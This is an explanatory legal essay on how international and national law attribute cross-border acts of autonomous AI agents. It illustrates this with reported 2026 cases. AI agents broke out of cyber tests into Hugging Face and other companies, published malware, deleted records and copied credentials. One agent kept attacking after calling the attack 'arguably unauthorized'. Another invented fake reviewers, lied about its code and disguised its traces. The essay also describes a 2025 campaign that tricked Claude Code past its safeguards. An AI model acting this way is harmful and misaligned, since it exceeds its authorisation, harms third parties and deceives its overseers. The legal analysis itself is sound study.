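# The legal status of autonomous AI agents acting in foreign networks and jurisdictions

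## How does the law treat a program that acts across borders?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model and tools such as a web browser or command line to pursue a goal over many steps, without a person approving each one. Agents book travel, write and repair software, gather research and test networks for weaknesses. They do much of this over the internet, so an agent running in one country may read, probe or change a computer in another during an ordinary task. The rules that govern such acts come mostly from older law, which States made with officials, ships, companies and human hackers in mind.

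An agent involves up to three parties: the developer, who makes the model; the operator, who runs the agent; and the user, for whom it acts. One company can be all three. Two countries also matter: the host State, from which the operator runs the agent, and the affected State, where the computers that the agent reaches are located.

### How an agent reaches a foreign server

*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes the loop that most agents run on. The model writes a plan, picks a tool, uses it, checks the result and decides on the next step. It may also store notes on what it has done and fetch outside data. An agent can chain together dozens of actions before a person reviews any of them.

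Nothing in that loop refers to a country. Suppose a user in Lisbon asks an agent for the cheapest replacement part for a water pump. The agent runs on a rented server in Ireland, queries a search engine and opens the sites of six suppliers. One supplier has a Portuguese web address but rents server space in Singapore, and the hosting company may move the site elsewhere before the agent's next visit. The user chose only the part and the agent only the supplier, so nobody chose to contact a server in Singapore. A person browsing the web also crosses borders without knowing it, but decides whether to go on when a login page appears. An agent may make that decision itself in the middle of the task, while the people behind it are doing something else.

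The number of agents makes it even harder to connect an act with a person. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and within days had more than 1.5 million agent accounts. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that only 17,000 people controlled them, an average of nearly ninety each. Agents often have no outward mark that distinguishes them from human users. They can also delegate work to other agents, an ability that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in its definition of an agent.

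### Five kinds of act

Much depends on what the agent does once it has found the foreign machine. Its acts fall into five kinds:

1. Reading public pages. The agent requests a page that the owner offers to anyone, and the server sends it.
2. Scanning for open services. The agent sends short probes to many machines to learn which programs on them accept connections, and often which versions they run.
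3. Getting past a login or block. The agent enters a stolen or guessed password, exploits a software flaw, or works around some other measure that the owner put there to keep it out.
4. Copying data. The agent takes files, messages or passwords and keeps them or sends them on. (The passing copy that any browser makes in order to show a page does not count.) The originals stay where they were, so the owner may notice nothing.
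5. Altering or disabling systems. The agent changes or deletes data, installs software, or stops a machine from working.

A single operation can involve nearly all of these acts. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to target technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), Claude tested the targets' systems for flaws and wrote code to exploit them. It then collected usernames and passwords, copied private data, sorted it by intelligence value and created backdoors, which are hidden ways back into a system. Creating a backdoor counts as altering a system even though nothing stops working. Csernatoni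 and Pawlak say the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation without human guidance.

### Two layers of law

National law binds people and companies, so a company that sends an agent into a foreign network may commit a crime under the laws of one or more countries. It does not breach the international rules between States, because those rules bind only States. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights call on companies to prevent harm, but as Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* points out, companies follow them voluntarily and no international body can enforce them.

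The main international text is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a UN body of legal experts, and lawyers widely treat its text, usually called the Articles on State Responsibility, as a statement of the customary rules, which bind States without a treaty. Under Article 3, a State cannot excuse a breach of international law by showing that its own law allowed or even required the act. Germany tried this argument in 1923, after it had relied on its neutrality orders to keep the steamship *Wimbledon* out of the Kiel Canal, and lost because the Treaty of Versailles obliged it to let the ship through. Likewise, if an intelligence service breaches international law by sending an agent into a foreign network, a valid domestic warrant does not excuse the breach. An act can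 also violate a State's own law without breaching any international obligation.

The agent itself is not a legal person in either layer, meaning someone who can hold rights and duties and answer for them in court. Companies are legal persons, so a legislature could in principle extend the category to software. So far the trend has been against doing so. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny AI personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, in a statement reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons, started from the position that AI has no legal personality in English law and therefore cannot be legally responsible for harm. The Law Commission of England and Wales has been more open to the idea. It thought it unclear that any present system was advanced enough for legal personality,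 but expected the option to attract more attention if the technology moved fast, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*.

In international law, the obstacle to treating an agent's conduct as an act of the State is the International Law Commission's commentary to Article 2, which finds such an act only where a person or group of people did something or failed to do it. This should be read narrowly, because the drafters were explaining that a State is an abstraction that cannot act by itself, and were not thinking about software. The commentary rules out an agent as the sole author of a State's act, but does not specify how much human involvement is enough when a ministry launches an agent that picks its own targets.

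So courts and governments have to look for someone behind the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) divides that search into four questions about every act: which legal person the agent was acting for, whether that person had authority for the act (including authority that one agent passed to another), whether the person had legal capacity, and what rights and obligations followed. According to the paper, no existing technical protocol or legal process provides the answers as fast as agents work, a problem it calls the legal attribution gap. Much of the gap concerns speed and evidence, since a court can often work out afterwards who ran an agent if someone kept the logs.

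Even when the person behind an agent is found, that person may not be liable for everything the agent did. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, said that OpenAI would have been liable if an employee had done the same thing, but that the law treats a break-in by an agent "very differently, at least for now" (quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*). The victim's legal position has changed much less. *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a note on the incident from the law firm HSF Kramer, finds that the duty to notify others of a breach is unchanged and that the uncertainty is on the attacker's side.

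### When a State commits a wrongful act

Article 2 of the Articles on State Responsibility defines an internationally wrongful act as an action or omission that is attributable to a State and breaches one of that State's international obligations. In the case about the American diplomats held hostage in Tehran, the International Court of Justice first considered how far the acts were attributable to Iran, and then whether they were compatible with Iran's international obligations.

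Attribution and breach are separate questions, as two hypothetical cases show. If a defence ministry's agent copies files from a foreign transport ministry, attribution is easy, and the argument will be about whether the copying breached an obligation. If a start-up's agent shuts down the booking system of a public hospital abroad, the harm is obvious, but no State has acted unless a government was behind the start-up.

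"Attribution" has two meanings that are often confused. Security analysts use it to mean finding which machine or group was behind an intrusion. In the law of State responsibility, it means finding that conduct counts as a State's own, and the International Law Commission says a factual causal link is not enough to establish this. A government that accuses a State of an intrusion needs both kinds of attribution. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal required a claimant to "identify with reasonable certainty the actors and their association with the State".

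The conduct of private persons does not in itself count as the State's, even if they are its nationals and act from its territory. The Commission reasons that a State should be responsible for what it does as an organisation, and that people who act on their own account are autonomous. A company's agent therefore falls outside the rules on State conduct unless a public body instructed, directed or controlled the company, or later adopted the act as its own. But a State may still be responsible for its own failure to act. If a crowd seizes an embassy, for example, the State may be responsible for failing to protect it, though not for the seizure itself. Albania incurred responsibility in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and warned nobody.

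Treaties and custom, not the Articles, determine what States owe each other, and therefore what counts as a breach. Whether a breach requires damage or an intention to harm depends on the particular obligation, because the Articles impose no general requirement of either.

Pacholska, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues that military AI raises no unique issues under the law of State responsibility. According to Just Security, however, an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a State, and responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, which may exclude harm caused by an agent's unpredictable behaviour. The two positions differ more in tone than in substance. Armies operate military systems, so the responsible State is easy to identify. Most of the difficulty arises with agents that private parties run.

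### Below the threshold of force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force between States, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack. A cyber operation is sub-threshold when it is too mild to count as a use of force or an armed attack. The usual test compares the operation's scale and effects with those of a physical attack. An intrusion that opened a dam and drowned people downstream would very probably be a use of force, but copying the dam operator's emails would not. The harm must also be connected to the State's conduct. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) separates factual causation, which concerns whether the harm would have happened anyway, from legal causation, which requires a link direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility.

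Reading, scanning, getting past a login and copying all leave the target system working. Only altering or disabling a system can do damage comparable to a physical attack, and most alterations do far less. Most of what agents do across borders therefore falls below that threshold.

An intrusion can be serious even if it breaks nothing. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes the theft, revealed in 2015, of background-investigation records on more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. US officials suspected China of directing it. A former head of the CIA and the National Security Agency called it "honorable espionage work". The hackers in the Volt Typhoon campaign got inside American critical infrastructure without breaking anything, so that they could use their access later.

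A "sub-threshold" operation may still be unlawful. The affected State may invoke the rule of non-intervention, which bans coercing another State in matters that it is entitled to decide freely. It may also invoke its sovereignty, although governments disagree on whether sovereignty is itself a rule that an intrusion can breach. However, it cannot respond with armed force in self-defence.

### Making law and enforcing it

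More than one country may want to apply its national law to the same act. The starting point for this problem is a collision on the high seas on 2 August 1926 between the French mail steamer *Lotus* and the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt*. The collier sank and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, a French lieutenant named Demons, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds. France protested that only French courts could try him, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice (1927), the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

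The judgment separates the power to make law, which lawyers call prescriptive jurisdiction, from the power to carry it out, which they call enforcement jurisdiction. A State may not "exercise its power in any form" on another State's territory unless a treaty or custom permits it. Its police cannot make arrests there, for instance. But a State has wide freedom to apply its own laws, in its own courts, to things that people did abroad, without pointing to a rule that permits this. GCSP's *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (2024), an expert group's report, keeps the same division for computer networks. Teaching material from Tampere University adds a third category, the judicial power to hear a case.

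Turkey won only on the President's casting vote, and later treaties reversed the outcome for collisions at sea. The distinction between the two powers survived, as did the Court's reasoning about effects. The Court noted that many countries treat an offence as committed at home if its effects occur there, even when the offender was elsewhere, and it knew of no government that had protested against this.

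One argument in the case, which could easily be made about AI agents, was that Demons had not meant to hurt anyone, and certainly had no guilty intention directed at Turkish territory, so the offence could not have happened there. The Court observed that the law punishes manslaughter for its effects more than for the offender's intention, and it found no international rule that obliged Turkey to accept the argument. An operator who never chose Singapore should therefore not expect international law to stop Singapore from applying its criminal law. Singapore's own law determines whether the offence itself requires intention.

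The affected State can make the intrusion a crime and issue a warrant, but it needs the host State's consent to enforce its law there, for example by searching the operator's office or seizing the server. It also needs consent to investigate remotely. According to UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime, investigators who enter a foreign system without permission violate the other State's sovereignty, even if they are only trying to trace or stop an attack. The same objection would apply if police sent their own agent after an intruding agent.

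### The order of inquiry

A freight company's AI agent, sent to collect sailing times, might guess a password on a port authority's server in another country and copy the berth schedule.

When a company's agent intrudes on a foreign network, the act is the company's unless a public body was behind it. The company owes no duties under the rules between States, so its act cannot breach them. If the host State's navy had run the agent, the dispute would centre on whether the act broke an international rule, and governments would disagree about the answer. The host State may still have owed a duty to prevent the intrusion even if the company acted alone, because that duty concerns the State's own conduct. Whether it did depends largely on what its officials knew and could have done. States dispute whether such a duty, which lawyers call due diligence, binds them in cyberspace at all.

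Under national law, the affected State can apply its hacking offences because the effects occurred at the port, and the host State can apply its own because the company ran the agent from there. If the company has no staff or property in the affected State, a prosecution there will not succeed without the host State's help.

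## What have AI agents done in outside networks during tests?

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each confirmed that agents under test had broken into the systems of outside companies. The tests measure how well a model can attack computers. In the best-documented cases they are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the agent has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a piece of secret text, the flag, that the testers have hidden there. The testers ordered attacks only on practice machines, so the intrusions into real companies were unsanctioned actions, meaning that the operator neither ordered nor approved them. In the Claude espionage campaign of 2025, by contrast, people chose the victims.

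OpenAI and Anthropic ran these tests without some of the safeguards that protect the public versions of their models, to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the evidence comes from the developers, who have a legal and commercial interest in how the events look. Hugging Face, the victim in the largest case, published its own account.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, published the first public account of the intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. An autonomous AI agent system had broken into some of the computers that run the company's live service. Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It saw no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. The company had reported the incident to law enforcement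 but did not know which model the agents ran on or whose they were.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. OpenAI was their developer, operator and user. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold commercially. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a flag. OpenAI had not given the agents direct internet access, but they got online, inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions, and broke in to get them.

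OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, that many agents had found the correct flag days earlier. They kept attacking because they wrongly expected the scoring to check their method as well, so the further intrusion did not improve their results. One agent wrote in its reasoning, the text a model produces while working out what to do, that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the intrusion continued.

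OpenAI's technical report gives the fullest list of the harm. The agents ran commands on 41 production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They took credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also started new workloads on Hugging Face's computing clusters and modified a private code repository, although the change never reached the live product. The data they copied included a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. They put some private material into public datasets on the platform, including a 16-megabyte encrypted archive. Hugging Face's first statement understates the harm because the company was still checking for effects on customers when it was released.

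Hugging Face and OpenAI measure the duration differently. Hugging Face's reconstruction, which skybrian quotes in the forum post *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions over about four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face says the agents were inside its own infrastructure for roughly two and a half days, which fits OpenAI's dates of 11 to 13 July. The agents spent the earlier period on other people's systems. By 04:01 on 9 July they were running commands with full control on an outside machine, according to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem, so the agreement between the two companies is not independent confirmation.

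Other people whose accounts or systems the agents used may also have claims. In July, OpenAI reported that the agents had used login details exposed online to enter four accounts on four other services. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read from the remaining two. The technical report also describes how the agents took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it to attack Hugging Face. Modal said that its own platform had stayed secure. An investigator who traced the attack only as far as the application might have blamed its owner.

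On 20 July, a week after the last recorded action, Hugging Face learned that OpenAI's agents were the source. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's own data was safe. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored externally, and told Hugging Face.

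OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs of trouble, which will matter wherever liability depends on what the operator knew. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed agents using the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run probing OpenAI's network, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator rights over an internal service and took it offline. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the events that led to the Hugging Face incident began the next day. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July alert did not see how significant the agents' behaviour was.

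In May, agents in other OpenAI runs had also used Hugging Face login tokens that users had left exposed online. They did so once to look for a file and once to create a repository. OpenAI has no evidence that the repository episode is connected to the July intrusion.

The countries where the servers were located are not public. OpenAI says the agents took credentials from servers in "four regions". A cloud region is a group of data centres, and one country may contain several regions, so the number of affected States is unclear.

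### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic reported three intrusions on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it added a fourth, which the first search had missed. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported after deliberately giving a Claude model internet access.

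All four incidents happened in exercises that a contractor, Irregular, built. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. In each of the seven runs, one agent worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours of active time.

Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and affected the same real company, which had the same name as the fictional target. In July, Anthropic reported that the model had extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to the September account, the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Many legal systems treat deletion as a separate offence from unauthorised access. The model had identified the company as real but assumed it was a permitted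 target because the names matched and the company was reachable from the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 harmed victims it had not selected. To attack its fictional target, it published a package containing malware on PyPI, a public site where programmers share code written in the Python language. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages for malware. The package sent that company's credentials back to the agent, which used them to enter one of the company's databases. Before the upload, the agent had also tried to use credentials for online payment services and to find cryptocurrency so that it could pay for a phone number. Those attempts failed, but they might still be relevant to a prosecutor.

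An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise and concluded that the target was real. Stopping limited the damage, but the model had already entered without authorisation. The decision to stop may have been luck, since the model usually carried on when Anthropic later re-ran the episode.

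The fourth incident was the earliest. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic found the case in August and has studied it less closely than the others. The agent apparently had no way to end the run, which is awkward for the operator.

The earliest of the first three incidents dates from April, but Anthropic did not notify the three organisations until 27 July. It had reached two of them by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. By September it had notified all the affected parties. Its spokesperson declined to identify the companies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Their countries and the locations of the 15 systems that ran the package are not public either.

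Anthropic and Irregular both contributed to the error, which Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding between them. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That approach to its internal reviews does not settle how a court would divide liability between the two companies.

### Why Anthropic revised its account

In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is a fault in how the models themselves behave. It reasoned that the models had attacked real systems because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they could reach was part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation. It had inferred the models' beliefs from their written reasoning, and had done so quickly to disclose the incidents promptly. Anthropic now says it should not have made such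 strong claims on that basis.

The July explanation never fitted Opus 4.7. Anthropic reported at the time that the model had carried on in all four runs after recognising that the company was real.

The new evidence was more important for Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet. It then concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. Anthropic later showed the same outputs to fresh copies of the model, one at a time and without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found weak evidence that its written statements did not always match its internal state.

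Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, a tendency to read evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and to "recklessness", by which it means a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. In criminal law, recklessness is a person's state of mind. Anthropic was describing a model, so it has not admitted that anyone on its staff was reckless. Its revised account makes it harder to blame the open connection alone. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents with access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's employees.

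### Google and Meta

After Anthropic's first disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two cases in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Meta confirmed a case on 5 August, and Google confirmed three intrusions on 18 September. These are weaker evidence of a pattern than independent cases would be, because the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases all arose in Irregular's tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular describes the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as one issue and says it told the four companies in late July. The Hugging Face intrusion does not fit that description, because it began in OpenAI's own research environment.

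Google's Gemini entered the protected systems of three companies in May, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). In one run, it was asked to retrieve information from the software of a fictional company that shared its name with a real business, and it guessed passwords until one let it into the real business's system. In two other runs, it found login details in public online repositories and used them to enter the other two companies' systems.

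According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model had believed the three websites were part of the authorised test. Google added that the model stopped after determining that they belonged to real companies, that it caused no damage, and that the behaviour was not misalignment. Anthropic had said something similar in July and later changed its mind, so Google's conclusion needs the same scrutiny. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) notes that the model reportedly retrieved no information from the systems. If that is right, the Google case involved little more than unauthorised entry.

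Google made sure that the three companies knew about the intrusions, but when they learned is not public. Google did not announce the intrusions when Irregular told it about them in late July, because it felt that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It has not named the companies or the version of Gemini. According to press reports, Irregular conducted the evaluation. If Irregular ran the agent, it was the operator and Google was only the developer, so a claimant might have to pursue Irregular first.

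Less is known about Meta's case. Meta admitted that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, as Reuters reported in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In a statement carried by CNN and reproduced in Willison (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said that its Muse Spark model had "exploited a security vulnerability" in the other company. Unnamed sources told The Information that the model also changed that company's internal systems, according to Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*. If their account is right, the case would be among the more serious ones.

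Meta promised a full retrospective, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, said in the same article that she was surprised the developers had not anticipated such incidents or watched their models in real time. Her criticism would help a claimant who had to show that the harm was foreseeable. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called in a letter for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose such incidents.

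### The cases compared

The table treats each of Anthropic's incidents as a separate case. "Not public" marks facts that the companies have withheld or have not reported.

| Case | Operator and task | What the agent reached | What it copied or changed | When the victim learned the source | Where the affected systems were |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI; exploit test software and retrieve a flag, with no direct internet access | 41 production servers, and accounts on other services | Copied four private code repositories, credentials and private data; modified a private repository | 20 July | "Four regions"; countries not public |
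| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 or later | Anthropic, in Irregular's exercise; capture a flag in a simulation, supposedly offline | One company's systems and database | Copied credentials and user data; deleted records | 27 July or later | Not public |
| Claude Mythos 5, April 2026 or later | As for Opus 4.7 | 15 systems that ran its package; a security company's database | Ran malicious code; copied credentials | 27 July or later | Not public |
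| Anthropic's research model, April 2026 or later | As for Opus 4.7 | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Read credentials; stopped on recognising a real target | 27 July or later | Not public |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | As for Opus 4.7 | Third-party systems | Not public | By September | Not public |
| Google's Gemini, May 2026 | Irregular or Google; in one run, retrieve information from a fictional company | Three companies' protected systems | Reportedly copied nothing, according to Kerns; no damage, according to Google | Date not public | Not public |
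| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, confirmed August 2026 | Irregular or Meta; a cybersecurity test, details not public | One company's systems | Changed internal systems, according to Reuters | Date not public | Not public |

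## When is an AI agent's act the act of a State?

Technical attribution traces an operation to its source, legal attribution makes it a State's own act, and political attribution is a public declaration, usually based on intelligence, that a State was behind it. Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* that a political accusation cannot by itself justify countermeasures, the otherwise unlawful steps that an injured State may take against a State that has wronged it. Countermeasures require a wrongful act that the law attributes to the State they target.

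The rules for attributing acts to a State are in Articles 4 to 11 of the Articles on State Responsibility. The UN counted 392 references to the Articles in 163 cases decided between 2001 and early 2016. Article 55 leaves room for special rules in particular fields, but lawyers dispute whether cyberspace has any. For now, they judge AI agents by the general rules, which were written for soldiers, police officers, contractors and rebels.

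### State organs

Under Article 4, the conduct of a State organ is the conduct of the State. An organ is any person or body within the State's structure, whatever its function or rank, so both the US National Security Agency (NSA) and a local tax office count. A body that national law does not list as an organ may still be one in fact if it depends completely on the State and works as its instrument. Chen and colleagues imagine a State setting up a team of government offices and a private security company to handle a cyber emergency. If the State keeps full authority over the team, the team's acts could be the State's even though no law recognises the team.

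Under Article 7, the conduct of a State organ counts as an act of the State if the organ acts in its official capacity, even if it breaks the State's own rules. If a military cyber officer uses official systems to disable another country's power grid without permission, that is still an act of the State, but breaking into a bank purely for private gain is not.

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) apply this to software in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*. They argue that when a military cyber command fields an autonomous system, attribution does not depend on who or what carried out the act. They criticise the common use of Article 8, which deals with private actors and requires much stricter proof of control. That criticism seems right, because nobody has to show that a ministry controlled each keystroke of its employee, and it would be strange to demand more when the ministry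 uses a program.

### The AI Security Institute's test

A real example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security staff noticed data leaving a test system on 28 July 2026 through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had been running seven models against two simulated networks, 122 times in all. In 10 of those runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes the Mythos 5 actions to nine of that model's 43 runs.

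In the worst run, an agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for a way into the simulated network. It found a public project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise and proposed a change containing malicious code. It then researched the project's maintainers and invented people to pressure them. The technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes targeted emails with malicious content and a second account that posed as an independent reviewer. When a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and timed the false reviewer's reply so that the two accounts would not look coordinated. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

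A maintainer refused the change. Someone suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, to which the agent briefly had access. An agent also left messages and accounts on GitHub for others working on the same challenge, and later agents used them. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do, so none of this was an escape. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going outside the intended scope.

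Article 4 is easy to apply to the Institute itself, which is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). A government department is an organ of the State, including the parts of it that do research. The staff who launched the runs were doing their official jobs, so running the test was the conduct of the United Kingdom.

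The 19 actions are harder to attribute to the State, because nobody at AISI ordered them. Read literally, Article 7 does not quite fit, because it covers organs, and persons or entities with governmental powers, that exceed their authority. The agent was none of these, and the staff did not exceed their authority. The better argument is that Article 4 already covers the agent's acts, because the Institute used the agent to carry out its test. The State could not then object that the agent went further than the Institute wanted. Under Article 7, a State is responsible even for an officer who disobeys a direct order, so it can hardly avoid responsibility for a program that was given no such order.

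Britain would gain little by arguing that its conduct ended with the launch of a test on a simulated network and that the rest was an accident. The relevant conduct would then be connecting the agents to the open internet without live monitoring, which was also the Institute's decision. How the conduct is described could still matter later, because launching an attack and failing to supervise a test may fall under different obligations. No international court has decided how to describe such a case.

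All 19 actions could be British acts without any of them breaching an international obligation. Most were failed attempts to persuade people to accept or run code. Those people could have been in any country, and approaching someone in Britain would not have intruded on another State. The clearest case of actual access was to an environment that someone had built to contain the malware. Governments disagree on whether even a successful intrusion into a working foreign system breaches sovereignty.

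In October, Järviniemi and colleagues reported on simulated replications of the incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar results. Attribution depends on the capacity in which the Institute acted, so these findings do not affect it, though they do bear on how much the models can be trusted.

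### Private bodies with public powers

Under Article 5, the acts of a body that is not a State organ count as the State's when the body is exercising governmental authority that the law gives it. Chen and colleagues give the examples of a private security firm that a government contracts for national cyber defence, and an internet provider that the law requires to carry out surveillance. The authority may come from a statute, an executive order or a contract.

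International law has no settled definition of "governmental authority". A rough guide is the old distinction between what a State does as a sovereign and what any business could do. A company whose agent intercepts foreign communications for an intelligence service very probably has governmental authority, while a travel company whose agent books flights for a ministry does not.

Article 7 applies here too, so if an empowered company's agent goes beyond what the company was allowed to do, the agent's act is still the State's, provided that the company was acting in its public role. This makes Article 5 much more favourable than Article 8 to an affected State when an agent has exceeded those limits.

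### Instructions, direction or control

Under Article 8, the conduct of private actors who have no public powers is an act of the State if they act on the State's instructions or under its direction or control.

Instructions are the simplest of these links. A hacker or a company does something because the State asked them to. The instructions need not be detailed, but they must cover the particular operation in which the violation occurred. Direction is a looser, continuing relationship in which the State leads without giving express orders. Chen and colleagues suggest that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, would be an example if anyone proved which State was behind it.

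Control has caused the most argument. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the United States would be responsible for abuses by the contras, the rebels it supported against Nicaragua's government, only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. As Malik and colleagues stress, even financing, organising and equipping the rebels, selecting their targets and planning operations as a whole did not meet that test. On the majority reading, the State must control the specific operation from start to finish and be able to make it fail. A State would meet the test if it secretly hired a software company to hide malicious code in a widely used program, supervised the work and made sure that the program reached the intended victims.

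The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a lower threshold in *Tadić* (1999). A State needed only "overall control" of an organised armed group, meaning that it financed, trained or equipped the group and also helped to organise or plan its activities. It did not have to be linked to each operation. The International Court of Justice rejected this as a test of responsibility in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, because it would stretch State responsibility too far.

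The case for overall control in cyberspace is that States use proxies to avoid responsibility and can keep their help just short of effective control. But the Netherlands, Brazil, Norway and Ireland have taken positions that support the *Nicaragua* test for cyber operations, and Chen and colleagues think it premature to say that the law has changed. Overall control might also help less than its supporters hope, because the tribunal designed it for armed groups with a real structure, and many hacker groups are loose collections of people who share a cause. Shelter, encouragement, money or tools are not enough on their own to attribute a group's acts to a State under Article 8.

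Suppose a State tells a contractor to copy files from one foreign server, and the contractor's AI agent then disables a hospital's network. Under Article 8, acts that go beyond the State's instructions are generally not attributable to it. But according to the International Law Commission's commentary, a State that had effective control of the operation remains responsible even if the contractor ignored particular instructions. An affected State would therefore want to know whether officials supervised the agent while it worked or only issued the order.

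### The 2025 espionage campaign

According to Anthropic, whose account the Lieber Institute quotes, the "Chinese state-sponsored group" behind the Claude espionage campaign chose the targets in advance and tricked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into bypassing its safeguards.

To attribute the campaign to China, an accuser has to connect the agent to the group and the group to the Chinese state. The first link is strong because people in the group chose the victims and set the agent to work. It remains strong even though the AI carried out most of the steps, just as a burglar who sends a trained dog through a window has still committed the burglary.

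The link to China is the problem. "State-sponsored" is not a legal category, and it could describe any of these arrangements:

- The group was a unit of an intelligence service, so Article 4 applies.
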